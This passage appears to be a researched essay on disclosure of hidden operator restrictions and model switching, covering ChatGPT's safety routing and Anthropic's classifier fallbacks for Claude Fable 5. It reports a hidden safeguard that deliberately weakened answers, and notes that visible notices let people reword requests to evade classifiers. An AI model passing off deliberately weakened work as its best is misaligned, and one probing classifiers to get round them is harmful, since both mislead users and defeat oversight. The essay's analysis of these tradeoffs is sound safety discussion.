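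The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 also generally puts operators above users, but it sets some protections for users that operators cannot remove. One is that Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it does not say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. When Claude declines part of a task, it should not deliberately give a weaker result while pretending to do its best. It may refuse to reveal the system prompt, but it should not deceive the user.

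An assistant may reasonably withhold details about conflicting instructions. A system prompt may contain commercial information or describe safeguards that would be easier to evade once known. An operator may have a sound reason for a restriction but not have explained it to the assistant, so any reason the assistant gave the user would be a guess. Arguing with instructions the user has never seen may also confuse the user.

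None of these reasons requires the assistant to hide that a restriction exists. The tutor could say, "I can only give hints here, not full solutions. Shall we start with the first step?" This tells the pupil that asking again will not help, without revealing anything else in the system prompt.

A published policy also does not guarantee how a model will behave. The studies above tested conflicts between equals, flawed tasks and incomplete instructions, but none measured how often an assistant tells a user that an operator's hidden instruction has overridden their request. Researchers could test this by giving an assistant the same request with and without a restriction in its system prompt, then asking users whether they could tell that a restriction applied and what they would do next.

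Users' guesses would matter because, as in the cold room, the right response depends on the cause. If the company forbids full solutions, the pupil can complain or use another service, but if the model cannot solve the problem, the pupil should distrust its hints as well. "I can't help with that" meets the minimum in Anthropic's policy, but it fits both cases and may leave the pupil with the wrong idea. "This service doesn't let me give full solutions" is only a few words longer and rules out the second explanation.

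## Should an AI service tell users when it switches models?

The AI tutor could tell a pupil about the company's restriction because it was in the system prompt. But an AI service can also resolve a conflict before any model replies. Many services let users choose among models that differ in ability, speed, tone and price. The provider may also have a safety rule that sends certain messages to a particular model, and that rule usually takes priority over the user's choice.

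The change of model is an indirect mode transition because the user only meant to send a message. Software around the models makes the change. A *router* picks a model for each message, and a *classifier*, usually a smaller AI system, checks for particular subjects. The model that replies takes no part in the decision and may have no information about it, so training models to explain conflicts in their instructions does not ensure that users are told about the switch.

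### ChatGPT's safety routing

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as "a single auto-switching system" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the switching software had failed for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering (quoted in Willison, 2025).

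OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that the company would soon send sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. This would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected" (quoted in Reece, 2025). OpenAI had therefore disclosed the rule in advance, but users who had not read the post would not have known about it.

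By late September OpenAI was testing the system, and users were complaining. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a broader category than acute distress. He said the router judged each message separately, any switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

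The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users of these switches. It also described one user's analysis, in which harmless emotional messages and questions about the model's persona often triggered a switch. Nield wrote in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the routing off. One user called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

On 3 October OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to a faster model, GPT-5 Instant, if the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI said in its release notes that GPT-5 Instant now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did. It also repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

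That autumn, OpenAI also labeled some rerouted replies "Used GPT-5", with an explanation that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to models that handle them with extra care. The release notes do not include the date OpenAI introduced the label, but users were discussing it in October in a forum thread started by Diana (2025), *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*. One participant said that the label did not appear in the mobile app, and that on a desktop computer it appeared only when the user hovered over a small icon.

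The label was better than having to ask, because only someone who already suspects a switch will ask, and the model's answer may be wrong. In a help article quoted in the same thread, OpenAI warned that a model could misidentify itself and called the label "the source of truth". Even a correct answer could mislead, because the router chose a model for each message separately. A user who asked "Which model are you?" might get an answer from their chosen model even though a different one had written the previous reply.

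The label did not clear up all the confusion. In the forum post *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user who had seen the label could not tell whether OpenAI had substituted the model or mislabelled the reply. Some participants in Diana's thread thought that OpenAI was routing messages to save money, and one claimed to have screenshots of rerouted messages that were not sensitive. Such screenshots would fit that theory, but a safety router that makes mistakes would explain them equally well.

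In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the complaints, from ChatGPT. OpenAI mentioned neither an end to safety routing nor a change to the label in its release notes up to August 2026, so ChatGPT's practice in late 2026 is uncertain.

### Claude's model fallback

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but adds classifiers. These are meant to detect offensive cybersecurity, some biology and chemistry, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*.

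Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a notice telling users that the model has switched and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. The menu then stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so it shows which model is in use, not just which one the user originally requested.

Anthropic announces the switch by default, but users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and try again or send it to a less capable model.

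| | ChatGPT, autumn 2025 | Claude apps, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How long the switch lasts | One message, judged separately each time | The rest of the conversation, or until the user switches back |
| What the user sees | At first nothing, then a label on some replies | A notice and a label |
| Whether the user can prevent it | No | Yes, by choosing to pause instead |

By October 2026 Anthropic had extended this practice to two later models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that "All fallbacks are transparent". The two later models refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, rather than passing these requests to another model.

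### What Anthropic hid at launch

Accounts of Fable 5's launch disagree about which model switches were hidden from users. Hyrax, a company that sells code review software, claims in its blog post *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched flagged requests to Opus 4.8 without telling users. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also describes a silent switch to a weaker model, but only for requests related to advanced AI development.

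The original system card, Anthropic's safety document for Fable 5, described a safeguard for language model development that "will not be visible to the user" (Willison, 2026). The same passage states that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead limit Fable 5's effectiveness by methods such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, according to a longer quotation in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the newsletter thezvi.

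The same passage contrasts this safeguard with those for cybersecurity, biology and extraction, which implies that users could see those from the start. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, written at launch, also reports that users received an explicit notice when the cybersecurity and biology filters were triggered. Hyrax's claim about Claude Code therefore conflicts with Anthropic's documentation, but the notice could still have been missing from one product on the first day.

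Anthropic announced the day after the launch that it would make the hidden safeguard visible. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, confirms that the safeguard's first version modified the model's capabilities while it was running, and that a fallback to an Opus model had replaced it. The intervention that Anthropic hid, and reversed within days, was therefore not a switch of models.

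Hyrax cites an estimate by Anthropic that the hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, or about three requests in 10,000, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But if the affected organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, roughly three in ten of their requests could have received weakened answers. The rate would have been lower if they sent more traffic than average.

The hidden safeguard used software around the model to deliberately weaken answers. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to pass off such answers as its best. A researcher who received a weakened answer might have blamed their own code or built further work on the result.

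Labels that name the model would not have revealed this, because the name was correct. OpenAI had a similar problem in January 2026, when it shortened some of GPT-5.2's thinking times and accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting too. It did not restore the setting until 4 February. Until then, users who chose Extended got the right model but less thinking than the setting normally provided.

### What developers receive

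Other companies' products send requests to Claude through a programming interface, or API. By default, the API blocks a flagged request instead of switching models, and returns a stop reason, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The response has the status code 200, which normally means that a request succeeded, so a program that checks only for error codes could treat the refusal as an ordinary answer.

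Developers who want an automatic fallback have to ask for it in every request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how the response then records a switch.

| When the switch happens | Marker while the text is arriving | Final usage record |
|---|---|---|
| Partway through an answer | Yes | Lists both models |
| Before the first word | No | Shows that the fallback model answered |
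| On an earlier message, so this one goes straight to the fallback model | No | Shows that the fallback model answered |

A developer who looks only for the marker will miss two of the three cases, so Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record. If a product runs several agents at once, only the agent whose request was blocked changes model, so the product's finished report could combine work from two models.

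Developers learn of these switches through the API, but their users learn of them only if the developers pass the information on. Anthropic's promise of a notice covers its own apps, not products that other companies build with its models.

### What users gain from knowing

The most direct argument for disclosure is that it gives users a choice. Someone who knows about a switch can rephrase the message, use another service or accept the new model. ChatGPT subscribers had paid for a service that let them pick a model, and some had picked GPT-4o for its tone. OpenAI judged GPT-5 Instant by how well it responded to distress. Even if that judgement was right, the new model might not have given those users what they wanted.

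Users also need to know about a switch to judge how far to rely on the work. In the system card, Fable 5 scores 29.3% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming test, while Opus 4.8 scores 13.4%. On Terminal-Bench, another programming test, their scores are much closer, at 84.3% and 82.7%. A switch could therefore make a large difference on one task and very little on another, and users who don't know about it can't take it into account when deciding how carefully to check the answer.

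The average rate of switching can be misleading. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, but classifiers stopped Fable in 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench trials. A company that assumed the general rate applied to its programmers could seriously underestimate how much of their work came from Opus.

Customers also need to know about a switch to make sense of their bills. Under the terms on its help page, updated since launch, Anthropic can charge users for a blocked request about biology, reasoning extraction or language model development even if Fable wrote nothing. If Opus then answers, Anthropic charges for that reply separately at Opus rates.

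Disclosure also helps users form an accurate mental model of the service. A person who sees a notice after certain biology questions can learn which subjects cause a switch. Without the notice, they may conclude that Fable is bad at biology. They also cannot report a mistaken switch they never noticed, and Anthropic uses such reports to make its classifiers more precise.

### The case for saying less

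When Anthropic abandoned the hidden safeguard, it explained why it had hidden it in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company argued that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust against probing, whereas a hidden one could be aimed more narrowly and released sooner, with few false alarms. It concluded that hiding the safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should be able to see its safeguards.

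The argument is still right that disclosure has a drawback. Someone with harmful aims who sees a notice after each flagged request can reword the request until the notices stop. To counter this, the provider may have to flag a wider range of requests, so more legitimate users lose access to the model they chose.

Biology shows how wide that range can become. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, partly because people can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. In August, the company retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. With that reduction, a teacher who had been getting 20 notices a month would get three, and the service would still announce every switch.

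Notices add more clutter when a router checks every message, because one conversation might produce many of them. In a conversation about distress, a prominent notice might also make the user feel watched or judged. A short line under the reply would be less intrusive, but it would need to appear on phones too.

### Saying that a switch happened, and saying why

A service can disclose a switch without revealing exactly what caused it.

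| What the service discloses | How it helps a legitimate user | How it helps someone evading the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| That a switch happened, and which model answered | They can judge the answer or go elsewhere | They learn that the service caught this attempt |
| The general reason, such as cybersecurity | They can rephrase, report a mistake or apply for special access | They learn which classifier to get around |
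| The exact passage or rule | They can remove an irrelevant trigger | They can disguise that passage and keep the rest |

There is a strong case for telling users that the model has switched, because they need to know this to judge the answer they received. The general reason is usually worth giving too, since services also switch models for reasons unrelated to safety. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI began using GPT-5.4 mini when paying users reached the usage limit of a larger model. Waiting will help a user who has reached a limit, but not one whose message a safety classifier has flagged.

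Disclosing the exact trigger is harder to justify, because it would most help people trying to get around the safeguard. Withholding it slows them down but does not stop them, since they can still try different wordings. Anthropic says it charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, which makes such attempts more expensive.

Sometimes a legitimate user cannot fix the problem without more detail about what caused the switch. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web pages and connected tools, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. Hyrax describes a report by Mike Famulare, a disease researcher, that a classifier flagged a bare "hello" in six sessions in a row. He concluded that the classifier was reacting to background text sent with every request, including the names of his connected data tools, which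 resembled terms from epidemiology.

A notice attributing the switch to Famulare's message would have been misleading, and editing the message would not have helped. The service could instead display, "A connected tool triggered our biology safeguard, so Opus answered." A researcher like Famulare would then know where to look. Someone probing the safeguard would learn a little more from this notice, but not the exact words that triggered it.
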